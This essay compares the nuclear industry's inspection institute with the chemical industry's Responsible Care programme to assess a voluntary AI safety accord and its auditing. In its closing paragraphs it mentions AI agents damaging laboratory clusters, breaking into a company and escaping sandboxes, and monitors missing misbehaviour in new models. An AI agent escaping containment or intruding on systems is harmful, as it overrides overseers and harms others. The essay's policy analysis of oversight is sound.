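Two older industries responded to disasters with voluntary safety programmes, but only one programme had real power over its members. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams of experienced staff, many from other operators, regularly inspected and graded each plant. The institute kept the grades from the public but disclosed them to the chief executives of all member companies when they met.

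Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere would endanger all of them. They also had financial reasons. Federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant, and the industry's own insurer considered the institute's grades when setting premiums.

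A public regulator that could close plants backed the institute's authority. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its top executives left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. The regulator also tightened its rules in this period, so the institute was not solely responsible for the decline.

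The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in the United States in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt the programme's principles on pollution, accidents and other risks. In the early years, members reported their own progress without independent inspection, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

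In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic releases from several thousand facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties.

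In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that the programme failed to reduce pollution, but they estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI follows the same pattern, laboratories will voluntarily catch agents that damage their own clusters but spend too little on preventing harm to others.

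The White House Accord currently looks more like Responsible Care than the nuclear institute, because it has no common inspectors, grades or penalties. Its use of outside auditors improves on Responsible Care's early years, but each company chooses its own auditor. The American Conservative argues against trusting METR as an evaluator, reporting that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. Nuclear operators funded their own institute, so industry funding does not have to weaken inspections if members cannot choose a gentler inspector.

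AI companies would struggle to copy the nuclear model in full. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without losing business, and they could often recover safety costs through regulated electricity prices. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and an inspector from one could learn how the other trains its models. Reactors also changed slowly, so a lesson from one plant remained useful for years, while a monitor that works on one AI model may miss misbehaviour in the next.

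Laboratories are also less dependent on one another's safety. No law requires Google to help compensate a company that OpenAI's agents break into, and customers did not abandon AI after July. Laboratories don't need permission to train models in the United States, so American regulators have none to revoke.

A failed voluntary programme would be harder to recognise in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because a 1986 law required facilities to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the industry's voluntary programme. There is no comparable public record of how often AI agents escape their sandboxes or how much of their activity each laboratory monitors.
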